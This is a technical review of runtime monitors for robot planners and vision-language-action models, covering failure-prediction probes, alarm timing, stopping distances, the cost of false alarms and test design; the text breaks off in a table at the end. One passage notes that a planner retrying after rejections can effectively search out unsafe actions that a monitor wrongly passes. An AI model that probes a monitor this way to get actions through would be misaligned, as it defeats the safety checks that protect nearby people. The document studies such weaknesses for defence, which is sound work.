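In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which cut its success rate from 57% to 17%. They trained a linear probe on OpenVLA's activations to recognise the last steps before a failure. On failed runs with the rectangle, the probe had an AUROC of 0.972, though the training and test runs began from identical situations. When they shifted the camera image instead, without retraining the probe, its AUROC fell to 0.689.

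On unaltered images, the same probe raised an average of 3.32 warnings per run. Some may have been justified, since only 57 of 100 runs with unaltered images had succeeded in the main test. But Mahato and Ren set the threshold at the 95th percentile of single-step scores, which makes frequent warnings likely. About 5% of all steps exceed it, or 15 steps in a run of 300. OGAM's 5% applies to whole runs, which means one false stop in 20 successful runs. A false-alarm rate is hard to interpret unless the builder states whether it is per step, per run or per hour.

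### Alarms before the failure begins

An alarm counts as a correct detection if the run eventually fails, even if nothing had gone wrong when the monitor raised it. Ahmed and colleagues checked when alarms occurred for the monitor that used all of OpenVLA's activations. Its AUROC was 1.00 and 0.91 on two sets of tasks, but between 29% and 38% of its alarms on them came before the failure began. For the version of MIND that combined several scores, the share was 7% to 21%.

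An alarm that comes before the recorded start of a failure may still be correct. The planner's internal features can change before its mistake becomes visible, and the robot can be off course well before the recorded start. Ahmed and colleagues set that start at the last time the robot drops the object, or at the time by which 90% of successful runs had reached a stage that the failed run never reaches, whichever is earlier.

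The monitor may also have learned to recognise situations in which the planner often fails, such as an awkward starting position. Recognising them could be useful before the task starts, but it provides no evidence about the current motion, and the same situations may not predict failure in another building.

Probably few of these early alarms were false alarms in runs that later failed for an unrelated reason, since the monitor flagged only 2% and 7% of successful runs on the two sets of tasks. Ahmed and colleagues also left the steps before the failure out of the training data, so the early alarms can't have come from labels for whole runs, which can teach a monitor to treat normal steps as failures.

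Researchers disagree about how to interpret early alarms. *SAFE* treats detection before the visible failure as an advantage because it leaves time to intervene. Ahmed and colleagues regard MIND's smaller share of early alarms as evidence that it responds to the failure itself rather than to earlier differences between runs. A builder with a simulator could test whether early alarms predict failure by restarting the planner many times, with small variations, from the moment of each early alarm and from the same moment in similar runs without an alarm. If the planner succeeds about as often in both groups, the alarms are not useful warnings.

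### Dangerous runs that succeed

Most of these studies label only whether the robot completes its task, so a run counts as a success even if the robot carries a knife past a child's face on the way to a drawer. Because the monitor's training examples and threshold come from successful runs, it may learn to treat this motion as normal. Such cases may be common, since many successful runs in Pham and colleagues' navigation tests included contact.

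Bhardwaj and colleagues came closer to measuring harm in their tests on a real robot, where some tasks required the robot to avoid spills. When the robot poured coffee beans into a bowl, the progress probe's AUROC for recognising failure was 0.26, much worse than guessing. They suggest that spilled beans occupy too little of the image to change the planner's features much. But the AUROC for this task was 0.84 when they trained the probe only on other tasks. Neither figure is reliable, because there were only 20 runs per task.

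Detecting task failure can still prevent some harm, because a failing robot may also be dangerous. Darwish and colleagues gave OpenVLA 87 unusual instructions, and it followed none of them. In 13 of these runs, it created a hazard nobody had asked for, such as tipping over a wine bottle or leaving a stove on. A monitor that needs three seconds of evidence might stop the robot before it leaves the stove unattended, but could be too slow to prevent a bottle from falling, which can take less than one second.

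A builder can measure how many dangerous successes a monitor misses by reviewing the successful runs for contacts, spills and near misses, and counting the runs with such events that the monitor did not flag. The builder should also remove every run with such an event from the set used to choose the threshold, since otherwise these runs would count as examples of safe behaviour during calibration.

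## Deciding what an alarm should trigger

A monitor usually raises an alarm during a task, and interrupting the robot can also cause an accident. The builder therefore has to choose a response to each alarm in advance and check that the robot will have time to carry it out.

### Six possible responses

| Response | What the robot does | When it can be dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Brakes to a standstill | It is in a traffic lane, or has a heavy load in the air above someone |
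| Hold | Keeps its position and grip under power | It is holding a pan over a flame, or squeezing someone's finger |
| Retreat | Moves back the way it came | Someone has stepped in behind it |
| Replan | Asks the planner for a different action | The planner misjudges the new action for the same reason as the old one |
| Switch to a simple controller | Follows a less capable controller with well-understood behaviour | It is already in a state that the simple controller can't recover from |
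| Ask a person | Waits for instructions | The hazard develops faster than the person can answer |

The right response to an alarm can change within a single task. A robot carrying a pot of boiling water can safely stop halfway across an empty kitchen, but if it stops while tilting the pot, the water keeps pouring. Opening the gripper frees a trapped finger but also drops the pot.

*HazardArena* (2026), a safety test for VLAs, blocks an action by commanding zero motion, and can also open the gripper. It does this mainly before the robot commits to the dangerous step, because intervening later can be physically unstable.

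If an industrial robot loses permission to continue partway through an action, stopping there can create its own risks, so factories need an approved way out of each action (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026, *Physical AI Safety*). Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing these exits by withdrawing permission at random points, comparing what the robot does with the approved exit, and recording how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors. A builder can test a monitor the same way, by triggering alarms at random moments in simulation and then on the real robot with harmless objects.

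A simple controller, as in Simplex, helps only if it takes over early enough. In the staircase example, the delivery robot was already too close to the edge for braking to help.

Some systems instead hand control to a more capable planner. *AEGIS* does this when a probe on a small VLA's internal activations signals trouble. Its rescue rate on tasks the small VLA would have failed was about 5 percentage points higher than that of matched controls. The stronger planner can help finish a task, but it is also a learned model and needs its own monitor.

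### Adding up the time

Between the appearance of a hazard and the start of braking, four delays add up. A camera has to capture the hazard and pass the image to the monitor, the monitor has to judge it, a second result may have to confirm the first, and the stop command has to reach the brakes. Call the total $t_r$. If the robot moves at speed $v$, brakes at a constant deceleration $a$, and a person approaches it at speed $u$, the distance it needs is

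$$D=(v+u)\,t_r+\frac{v^2}{2a}+\frac{u\,v}{a}.$$

The first term is the distance that the robot and the person close before braking starts. The second is the robot's braking distance, and the third is how far the person walks while the robot brakes.

Suppose a depth-camera check receives an image of the hazard within 0.05 seconds, takes 0.02 seconds to evaluate it, waits 0.03 seconds for a second result, and takes 0.05 seconds to signal the brakes, for a total of 0.15 seconds. A VLM that takes 0.5 seconds per image may still be processing an older image when the hazard appears. In the worst case, it takes 0.5 seconds to finish that image, 0.5 to evaluate a new one, 0.5 to confirm the result, and 0.05 to signal the brakes, for a total of 1.55 seconds.

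The table applies these delays to an arm that moves at 0.5 metres per second and brakes in 0.2 seconds, and to a mobile robot that moves at 1 metre per second and brakes in 1 second.

| | Arm, depth check | Arm, VLM | Mobile robot, depth check | Mobile robot, VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time before braking starts | 0.15 s | 1.55 s | 0.15 s | 1.55 s |
| Distance needed, still obstacle | 0.13 m | 0.83 m | 0.65 m | 2.05 m |
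| Distance needed, person approaching at 1 m/s | 0.48 m | 2.58 m | 1.80 m | 4.60 m |

If a box appears half a metre in front of the arm, the arm will hit it in one second unless it is stopped. The depth check stops the arm in time, but the VLM's stop command would arrive half a second after the collision.

A robot needs even more room if it finishes its current action chunk before stopping. With π0, this can delay the stop by as much as 0.8 seconds, in which time the arm would move another 40 centimetres. Waiting for confirmation reduces false alarms, but the mobile robot travels another half a metre during the wait with the VLM, and would travel another three metres under OGAM's three-second rule.

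A robot can gain time by slowing down at the first warning and stopping only if a second result confirms it. At half speed, the mobile robot with the VLM needs 0.90 metres to stop for a still obstacle, instead of 2.05 metres at full speed.

### How early vision-language models warn

A monitor that forecasts danger can start this process before the hazard is close. Farooq and colleagues tested how well three VLMs forecast danger on 34,912 frames from 25 recordings of mobile robots, in two indoor sets and one set from outdoor crowds. The VLMs were versions of Qwen, InternVL and LLaVA with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They received between 2 and 32 recent frames, sometimes with motion and laser measurements, and classed each situation as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The correct labels came from contact and distance measurements. For example, for one robot "unsafe" meant an obstacle within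 0.35 metres.

The models almost never recognised danger once it had arrived. Across all 96 combinations of model, input and number of frames, none labelled more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames as unsafe. The researchers therefore counted "potentially unsafe" as the warning and measured how long before each unsafe event it came. The robot needs at least

$$T_{\text{required}}=T_{\text{reaction}}+\frac{v}{a}+T_{\text{margin}},$$

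where $v/a$ is the braking time. A warning with less notice than this is too late. One that comes up to five seconds before the last useful moment is actionable, and an even earlier one is too early. An event is missed if no warning comes before it starts.

The recordings contained 86 unsafe events. Farooq and colleagues reported timing for 24 versions of Qwen and InternVL, including these:

| Version | Actionable | Too early | Too late | Missed |
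|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, 2 frames | 19 | 49 | 11 | 7 |
| InternVL, 6 frames | 18 | 51 | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen, 6 frames plus motion and laser data | 15 | 51 | 12 | 8 |

The six-frame version of InternVL warned before 84 of the 86 events, but only 18 of the warnings were actionable. It labelled just 54% of all frames correctly, so it may have warned before so many events partly because it warned often. With a stricter limit of one second instead of five, no version gave more than 9 actionable warnings.

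Whether an early warning is a problem depends on how the robot responds. A robot that stops for every warning would spend much of its time standing still, while one that only slows down could tolerate many early warnings. The robots in the recordings did not react to the warnings, so the study can't show which response would have worked. Farooq and colleagues also don't give the reaction time, braking rate or margin they assumed, so a builder can't tell whether the VLM's computing time fits within the time allowed.

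### When a verdict gets old

A slow monitor's last verdict stays in force until the next one arrives. *HazardArena* runs its judge at the start of a task and then about every 20 control steps, and applies the latest verdict in between. If a VLM classifies something beside the arm as a box and a person then reaches over the box, the robot may keep treating the whole area as harmless until the next check.

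Always assuming that a person is present would avoid this, but the robot would then stop for every box. A compromise is to widen the safety distance as the verdict ages. Let $p$ be the system's estimate of the chance that the object is a person. After a verdict of age $t$, the estimate drifts back towards a cautious default $p_0$:

$$p(t)=p_0+(p_{\text{last}}-p_0)\,e^{-t/\tau},\qquad D(t)=D_{\min}+p(t)\,D_{\text{person}}.$$

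Here $p_{\text{last}}$ is the estimate just after the verdict, $\tau$ sets how quickly the verdict loses its influence, $D_{\min}$ is the distance the robot keeps from any object, and $D_{\text{person}}$ is the extra distance it keeps from a person. Suppose $D_{\min}$ is 5 centimetres, $D_{\text{person}}$ is 40 centimetres, the default is 0.8, a verdict of "box" lowers the estimate to 0.1, and $\tau$ is one second.

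| Age of the "box" verdict | Chance of a person | Safety distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.10 | 9 cm |
| 0.5 s | 0.38 | 20 cm |
| 1 s | 0.54 | 27 cm |
| 2 s | 0.71 | 33 cm |

The system must measure a verdict's age from when the camera took the image. If the VLM takes half a second to respond, its verdict is half a second old on arrival, and the distance should be 20 centimetres. A system that measures age from when the verdict arrives would use 9 centimetres instead.

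The method also assumes that the estimate is never far too low while a person is present. If the estimate is too low, the distance falls short of the full 45 centimetres by $(1-p)\,D_{\text{person}}$. For a fresh but wrong "box" verdict, the shortfall is 36 centimetres, and a fixed buffer large enough to cover it would make the ageing rule almost pointless. The rule therefore protects against changes in the scene after a verdict, but not against a verdict that was wrong from the start.

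Several details can undo this protection. A faster sensor has to track the object's position, and if the track jumps, the estimate must return to the default, because the sensor may now be tracking a hand. A missing or unreadable answer must not count as "box". After a verdict of "person", the same formula shrinks the distance as the verdict ages, so a cautious builder would keep the full distance until a new verdict clears the area.

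### Whether the robot can still recover

An alarm can arrive in time to stop the robot but too late to save the task. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measures this in a simulator. As a VLA attempts a task, the experiment saves the complete state of the robot, scene and planner after every action chunk, then returns to the saved states and tries two responses.

The first response lets the planner continue, with small random disturbances to its movements. The second is a scripted recovery: the arm freezes, puts down anything it is holding, pulls back and returns control to the planner. Each response gets 4 trials from each saved state, or 16 if the result is close to the criterion for success. The original limit of 220 steps still applies, so a late recovery leaves little time to finish the task.

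Let $Q(s_t,a)$ be the chance that response $a$, started from the saved state $s_t$, completes the task within the remaining time. The recoverability horizon is the latest saved state from which at least one response has an even chance:

$$H=\max\Big\{t:\ \max_a Q(s_t,a)\ge 0.5\Big\}.$$

The researchers use a cautious estimate of $Q$ instead of the raw success rate, so that a few lucky trials don't make a state count as recoverable. In one failed run, step 48 was the last recoverable state, and by step 56 the chance of recovery had fallen below the threshold.

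The table shows how many failed runs had at least one recoverable state under each response. LIBERO-Plus is a set of simulated tasks with disturbances such as sensor noise. In the last two rows, the researchers weakened the planner by adding random errors to its movements.

| Planner and test | Failed runs | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable by script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Plus | 66 | 14 | 33 |
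| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, moderate errors | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, larger errors | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the top row, 34 of the 66 failures were recoverable when either response was available, while 14 were recoverable by continuing alone. The remaining 32 failures had no recoverable state under either response. When the researchers repeated 61 of the 66 failures without random disturbances, continuing never succeeded, but 31 still had a recoverable state with the script.

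The script rescued no more of π0.5's failures than continuing did, and it made outcomes worse for the weakened planners. Random errors had caused many of the weakened planners' failures, so continuing with smaller errors often succeeded, while the script used up 20 to 30 steps. A fallback that works for one planner therefore needs testing again with another.

For OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, the median horizon for continuing was step 44. In the runs where these events occurred, this was typically 7 steps after the first grasp attempt and 34 steps before the robot dropped the object. A monitor that waits for a visible mistake, such as a drop, would usually trigger this response too late. With the script, the median horizon was step 64.

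In the runs where the researchers could compare alarm times with the horizon for continuing, every monitor they tested raised more than half of its alarms after the horizon. But alarms at random times also came after the horizon in about 73% of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures, so late alarms alone don't prove that a monitor is bad. The horizon also concerns finishing the task, so an alarm that comes after it may still prevent an injury.

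### Whether acting on the alarm is worth it

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also ask when a robot should stop, have its scene reset and start again. They measure time in resets, counting a typical successful run as 0.1 resets. A failing run will need a reset anyway when its time runs out, so stopping it early saves only the remaining time. A false alarm wastes much more than that, because it ends a run that would have succeeded and adds a reset and another attempt.

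The monitor breaks even when the savings equal the losses, which happens at a false-alarm rate of

$$f^*=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,c\,(T_f-t_d)}{1-c\,(T_s-t_{fa})+C}.$$

In the numerator, $p$ is the share of runs that fail, $d$ is the share of failures the monitor detects, $c$ is the cost of one step, $T_f$ is the length of a failed run, and $t_d$ is the average time of a correct alarm. In the denominator, $T_s$ is the normal length of the successful runs the monitor interrupts, $t_{fa}$ is the average time of those interruptions, and $C$ is the expected cost of completing a task if the robot ignores all alarms.

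One of the monitors raises an alarm when the gripper has hardly moved for some time. With OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, 13.7% of runs failed and the monitor detected 87.9% of them. A typical successful run took 97 steps, so each step costs 0.1/97, or about 0.00103 resets. The calculation then goes as follows:

- Correct alarms came at step 133 on average, 87 steps before the limit. Each saved 87 × 0.00103 = 0.090 resets, or 0.079 per failure after allowing for missed ones.
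- False alarms came at step 61.9 on average, in runs that would have finished at step 116. Each cost one reset, minus 0.056 for the time not spent, plus 0.297 for completing the task afresh, which makes 1.241.
- There were 0.137/0.863 = 0.159 failures per successful run.

The break-even rate is therefore 0.159 × 0.079 / 1.241, or about 1.0%. The researchers had set the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5%, but the rate on new runs was 7.25%. Acting on the alarms led to 0.084 more resets per completed task than ignoring them, an increase of 28%.

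Better detection alone can't make alarms worth acting on. Even if a detector recognised every failure at the first step, its false-alarm rate could be no higher than 2.8–3.3% with OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0–2.4% with π0.5 before acting on its alarms became worse than ignoring them. Across 15 combinations of monitor and test, acting on the alarms was never clearly better overall than ignoring them, although standard measures of detection and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons.

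A monitor's value depends on both what its alarm triggers and how often the planner fails. Using the scripted recovery instead of a reset reduced the added overhead by a factor of 3 to 13, but still no monitor was clearly worthwhile for the two unweakened planners on LIBERO-Plus. For a weakened planner that failed in 34% of runs, a monitor modelled on *SAFE* saved a small amount, 0.043 resets per task. At that failure rate there are 0.52 failures per success, so the benefit of catching failures more easily outweighs the harm from the same false-alarm rate.

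### Adding the cost of harm

This calculation counts only time and resets. All 262 failures in the study were runs that reached the time limit, and the formula doesn't account for failures in which the robot may break something or hurt someone.

To include harm, let $L$ be the average harm done by a failed run, measured in resets, and let $r$ be the share of it that a correct alarm prevents. The break-even rate becomes

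$$f^*=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,\big[c\,(T_f-t_d)+r\,L\big]}{1-c\,(T_s-t_{fa})+C+\frac{p}{1-p}L}.$$

The denominator has a new term because the attempt that follows a false alarm may fail and cause harm. The table again uses the OpenVLA-OFT figures and assumes for now that successful runs and the stops themselves do no harm.

| Average harm per failed run | Alarm prevents half of it | Alarm prevents all of it | Ideal detector |
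|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| 0.1 resets | 1.6% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| 1 reset | 5.9% | 10.9% | 13.9% |
| 10 resets | 25% | 50% | 57% |

If a reset costs $5 of a worker's time and one failure in a hundred breaks a $500 gripper, the average harm per failure is $5, or one reset. The monitor with a 7.25% false-alarm rate is then worth using if its alarms prevent all of the damage, but not if they prevent half. The average harm must be at least about 0.6 resets to justify the monitor if it prevents all of the damage, and about 1.3 if it prevents half. The finding that even an ideal detector must keep false alarms to 2 to 3% therefore applies to harmless failures, not dangerous ones.

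For injuries, the formula's result depends on probabilities that are very hard to measure. If someone considers a serious injury as bad as a million resets, one such injury per million failures raises the average harm per failure to one reset. Testing a few hundred failures can't distinguish that rate from zero, or from a rate ten times higher. A builder may therefore prefer to set a limit on the risk of injury first, and use the formula only to choose among responses that stay within the limit.

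The share of harm prevented also depends on when the harm occurs. An alarm at step 133 can't prevent damage from a bad grasp at step 40. The formula also counts stopping a dangerous run as a false alarm if the run would have completed its task.

Stopping can itself do harm, for example if the robot drops what it is carrying. In the original calculation, a correct alarm saves only 0.09 resets. If each stop causes damage equivalent to 0.1 resets on average, and the failures are otherwise harmless, the monitor does more harm than good even if it never raises a false alarm.

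## Measuring what a monitor catches and what it wrongly passes

Whether an alarm is worth acting on depends on how many unsafe actions the monitor flags and how many safe ones it interrupts. A badly designed test can get both figures wrong by a large factor. A sound test has six steps:

1. Define the unsafe event, and how soon after the action it must happen to count.
2. Collect actions that the planner proposed and its own check passed, including enough unsafe ones.
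3. Execute each action, usually in simulation, and label it by what physically happened.
4. Divide the cases into training, calibration and test sets, keeping related scenes together.
5. Fix the monitor's model, prompt and thresholds before looking at the test set.
6. Report conditional coverage, the false-alarm rate and the risk after a pass, with the number of independent cases behind each.

### Defining the unsafe event

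Two people who review the same recording should count the same unsafe events. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026), a simulation study of a rover with a learned planner, makes this possible by defining a hazardous action as an irreversible action that the system sends to the rover while at least one of the action's preconditions is false in the simulator's record of the world. Each execution counts once, and withheld actions don't count. The planner's and monitor's estimates of the world at the time don't affect the count.

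The time horizon affects the count too. If a robot leaves a cup on the edge of a table and it falls two seconds later, the action counts as safe under a one-second horizon, and the monitor's pass counts as correct. The main benchmark in *WAtcher* counts hazards during the one-second action chunk, plus falls up to half a second after the gripper releases an object. A builder should choose a horizon long enough for the harm in question to develop.

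For monitors that watch whole runs, the definition must also specify when a run ends. Tests often stop a run once the robot succeeds but let a failing run continue to a time limit. Failing runs then last longer, so a monitor can score well just by raising an alarm whenever a run gets long. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a clock that counts steps and uses no sensors. On a simulated pushing task, the clock had a balanced accuracy of 97%, compared with 71% for FIPER, which monitors camera images and proposed actions.

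The lengths of the runs determine the best score that such a clock can reach:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}\le\tfrac12\Big(1+\max_{\tau}\big[F_S(\tau)-F_F(\tau)\big]\Big),$$

where $F_S(\tau)$ is the share of successful runs that have ended by step $\tau$, and $F_F(\tau)$ is the same share for failed runs. If 90% of successful runs and no failed ones have ended by step 30, an alarm at that point scores 95%. This ceiling was at least 76% in 21 of the 25 published sets of runs that Li and colleagues examined. In a controlled test on 816 new runs of a VLA, changing only the rule for ending a run raised the clock's score from 50% to 96.5%.

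Comparing runs at the same elapsed time, and including only those still going, fixes this. The clock then scores exactly 50%, which is chance. A quarter of the way through the pushing task, FIPER scored 53%, so most of its apparent skill on this task disappeared. It did better than chance at that point on two other tasks. When Li and colleagues used a score that gives more credit for early alarms, the clock never clearly beat FIPER.

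### Collecting actions that the planner passed

The test set should consist mainly of actions that the robot would have executed without the monitor. Staged accidents are easier to produce but can be easier to detect, as they were for Safe-Guard.

To label an action that the monitor blocks, the builder can save the simulator's state, execute the action with the monitor switched off, and then restore the state. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also save and restore the simulator's state.

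Even a test on a fair sample of ordinary proposals can overstate how well a monitor will perform in use. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 systems that judge robot behaviour, notes that a monitor controlling execution has to judge actions selected by a search, and the search can lead to exactly the cases the monitor gets wrong. All the accuracy figures in the survey came from cases that had not been selected this way.

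A planner that tries again after each rejection carries out a crude search for unsafe actions that the monitor accepts. If it keeps proposing unsafe actions and the monitor passes each with an independent chance of 25%, there is a 58% chance that at least one passes within three attempts. The builder should therefore also test the whole loop, with retries, and search deliberately for such actions. The results of that deliberate search belong in a separate table because they show that a weakness exists, but not how often the robot will encounter it.

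### Finding rare cases and correcting for the search

A good planner may propose so few unsafe actions that collecting them at random would take years. *CrashDojo* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses accident records to build dangerous traffic situations for self-driving planners. It uses a typology of pre-crash situations and US crash statistics to choose another vehicle and a manoeuvre, such as braking ahead of the car or cutting into its lane. It fixes the vehicle, manoeuvre and timing before the simulation starts, then adjusts the vehicle's path as the car under test reacts, so a car that brakes early still faces the same kind of challenge.

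Steering the chosen vehicle towards a conflict with the car under test made collisions between them much more common. With a learned planner called Diffusion Planner, the two collided in 23.0% of simulated runs with this guidance and 9.0% without it. With a simple rule-based planner, they collided in 14.7% of runs with guidance and 4.3% without. Each percentage is based on 300 runs.

*ROBOGATE* (2026) concentrates its robot arm simulations near the boundary between success and failure. One arm's success rate fell below 50% when the friction coefficient dropped below about 0.49. These are task failures, so a builder would still have to check which are dangerous.

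These percentages don't measure how often accidents happen in ordinary operation. Even the 9.0% comes from scenes that the researchers selected because at least two vehicles could cause a conflict. Jing and colleagues also point out that their selection score is not a collision probability, so it can't be used to convert the test results into an accident rate on real roads.

Correction is possible when the builder selects cases from a known collection and records how. Suppose a robot has logged 100,000 actions that its planner passed. A rough risk score marks 2,000 of them as risky, and the builder labels a random sample from each group:

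| | Logged actions | Labelled | Unsafe | Unsafe and missed by the monitor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks risky | 2,000 | 200 | 60 | 6 | 10 |
| Looks ordinary | 98,000 | 400 | 2 | 1 | 245 |

A simple count gives a miss rate of 7 in 62, or 11%. But each labelled action in the top row stands for 10 logged ones, and each in the bottom row stands for 245. The weighted miss rate is

$$\frac{6\times10+1\times245}{60\times10+2\times245}=\frac{305}{1{,}090}\approx28\%.$$

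The weighted figure is the appropriate estimate for the logged actions, but it depends heavily on the two unsafe cases in the bottom row. If the monitor had caught both, the weighted figure would have been under 6%. The builder should therefore label many more ordinary-looking actions before trusting either figure.

### Checking the labels

Labels should come from recorded events such as contacts, forces and falls. A VLM is a poor substitute because it may make the same mistakes as the monitor. Wan and colleagues describe tests in which leading models got wrong outcomes that people found easy to judge, for example by classing a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success. In another test they cite, a checker's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between real video and video generated by a world model.

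When unsafe actions are rare, a small labelling error rate can badly distort a monitor's measured coverage. If the labelling software wrongly marked 1% of the 8,940 safe actions in the opening example as unsafe, it would add 89 false hazards to the 60 real ones. The monitor would flag only about 5% of the false hazards, so its measured conditional coverage would fall from 75% to 33%. Labelling unsafe actions as safe can also hide real misses. A person should therefore review every case labelled unsafe and a random sample of the rest.

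In *Rewarding Success as Risk*, Jiang (2026) found a serious labelling fault in VLA-Arena, a public leaderboard that gives VLAs a safety cost as well as a success rate. One rule adds to the cost if an object has fallen. The rule compares the object's final pose with a stored starting pose, but many of the stored poses were wrong. Some were about 7 centimetres too high, so an object that had never moved seemed to have dropped. For teapots, the software stored a random starting angle and then rearranged the scene without updating that angle.

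Jiang exposed the fault by running the test with a robot that never moved. The rule reported a fall in 87% of the teapot trials and in all 1,950 trials with the objects whose stored height was wrong. A later version of the software reported no falls in the 5,720 trials.

The faulty version applied this rule only when the robot completed its task, so a VLA that succeeded more often accumulated a higher safety cost. Jiang scored the same recorded runs of two VLAs with both versions:

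| | Success rate | Safety cost, faulty version | Safety cost, later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 89% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| SmolVLA | 36% | 3.9 | 15.3 |

The two versions ranked the VLAs in opposite orders, although the robots had behaved identically. Without the fall rule, the faulty version gave the two VLAs nearly equal costs. The later version's costs aren't a validated safety ranking either, because almost all the difference between the VLAs comes from failed runs. Of the 30 leaderboard entries, 26 have scores that fit the faulty family of versions, but this doesn't prove which version produced them.

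A builder can run the same test first, since a motionless robot in a stable scene should cause no hazards. Jiang also recommends recording the version of the scoring software, reporting costs separately for successful and failed runs, and logging each rule's verdict in each run. With these logs, researchers can correct the scores later without repeating the experiment.

The simulator's physics can also be wrong. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) examines artefacts in simulated contact, which can make objects jump or pass into each other. The study labelled 200 of 4,800 simulated runs and weighted each by the share of runs it represented. Its results imply that about 5% of the runs contained an artefact, but these runs could make up a large share of the apparent accidents.

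### Keeping the test separate

A monitor can score well by memorising scenes if neighbouring images, repeated attempts in one room or altered copies of one accident are split between the training and test sets. The builder should therefore keep each scene within one set, and each building within one set if the robot will work in new buildings.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, took this precaution with software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They divided the images by runway, with 22 runways for training, 5 for validation and 79 others for testing. A random split would have put near-copies of the same view in more than one set.

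Test data can also leak into the monitor through its settings. Li and colleagues found that FIPER's published procedure uses scores on the test runs to set the time window's length and the threshold type. When they chose these settings on half of the runs and tested them on the other half, the score that rewards early alarms fell by 0.04 on average, and by 0.15 on one task.

The builder should also decide in advance which runs count. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* used one fixed prompt for all 165 full-system runs and kept every run in which the planner gave up, the perception software made a mistake or the robot failed to handle an object. The researchers repeated only runs that a fault in the simulator or its supervision interrupted. If the builder changes a prompt or threshold after seeing the test results, the next test needs new cases.

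### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Counts don't show how bad each unsafe action is or how much harm a stop causes. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that can account for both. They designed the measures for monitors of perception software, but these also work for planners.

For each test case $x_i$, let $S$ be a score for how safely the rest of the run goes and $M$ a score for how much of the task the robot completes. The subscripts show whether the planner runs alone, with the monitor, or as an ideal planner that makes no mistakes:

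$$\text{safety gain}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[S_{\text{monitored}}(x_i)-S_{\text{alone}}(x_i)\big],$$

$$\text{residual hazard}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[S_{\text{ideal}}(x_i)-S_{\text{monitored}}(x_i)\big],$$

$$\text{availability cost}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[M_{\text{alone}}(x_i)-M_{\text{monitored}}(x_i)\big].$$

Safety gain is the harm the monitor prevents, and residual hazard is the harm that remains. Together they equal the harm the planner would cause without the monitor. Availability cost is the useful work lost because of the monitor.

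If every unsafe action does the same harm and stopping does none, the measures can be computed from counts. In the opening example, the planner outputs 9,000 actions. The monitor flags 45 of the 60 unsafe ones and 447 safe ones, so the safety gain is 45/9,000 = 0.50%, the residual hazard is 15/9,000 = 0.17%, and the availability cost is 447/9,000 = 5.0%. Conditional coverage is the safety gain divided by the sum of safety gain and residual hazard, or 45/60 = 75%. The risk after a pass is the residual hazard divided by the share of actions that the monitor passes, or 15/8,508 = 0.18%.

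The measures are more informative when harms differ. Suppose 50 of the 60 unsafe actions are light bumps and 10 crush a finger, and the builder considers a crushed finger ten times as bad:

| | Unsafe actions | Harm of each | Flagged | Missed | Harm prevented | Harm remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light bump | 50 | 1 | 43 | 7 | 43 | 7 |
| Crushed finger | 10 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 60 | – | 45 | 15 | 63 | 87 |

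The monitor still flags 75% of the unsafe actions, but it prevents only 42% of the harm. Per action the planner passes, the safety gain is 63/9,000 = 0.0070 and the residual hazard is 87/9,000 = 0.0097. The weights are a matter of judgement, so the builder should also publish the separate counts.

Guerin and colleagues show how much the choice of scores can matter. In a simulated test, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and a car braked if its software detected the pedestrian. A monitor stopped the car when the camera image had too little contrast or the detections were inconsistent. Across 53 simulations, most of them with deliberately damaged images, the monitor caught 76% of the detection errors and reduced availability by only 0.065.

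The same monitor did much worse when measured by accidents. It prevented half of them but cut driving time by 80%. A single false alarm ended the drive because the simulation never let the car start again, so even a low false-alarm rate per image greatly reduced driving time. The share of accidents prevented is uncertain because only about eight simulations, or about 15%, would have ended in an accident without the monitor.

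A rejection can make the outcome more dangerous. Guerin and colleagues also tested a monitor that rejects landing sites for a drone in an emergency. If it rejects every site, the drone stops its motors and descends by parachute wherever it is. The monitor's safety gain was 0.81 when they scored each site separately, but only 0.11 when they scored where the drone finally landed, because the monitor sometimes rejected good sites when there was no safe alternative. The residual hazard was nearly the same, at 0.20 and 0.21 respectively.

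### Comparing the monitor with simpler ones

A monitor that rejects a share $q$ of all actions at random catches a share $q$ of the unsafe ones on average, so a test should compare each monitor with random rejection at the same rate.

The landing study by Dario and colleagues shows why. Without a monitor, the runway software missed the runway or marked its position too inaccurately in 20.2% of the 2,212 test images. The researchers added three monitors. One checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the range the system was designed for, another looks for unusual brightness and similar image properties, and the third looks for unusual patterns in the software's internal features. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the published figures.

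| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Safety gain of random rejection | Errors among passed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 20.2% |
| Aircraft position | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 20.5% | 0.041 | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.1% | 0.039 | 19.9% |
| Internal features | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 10.6% | 0.021 | 18.1% |
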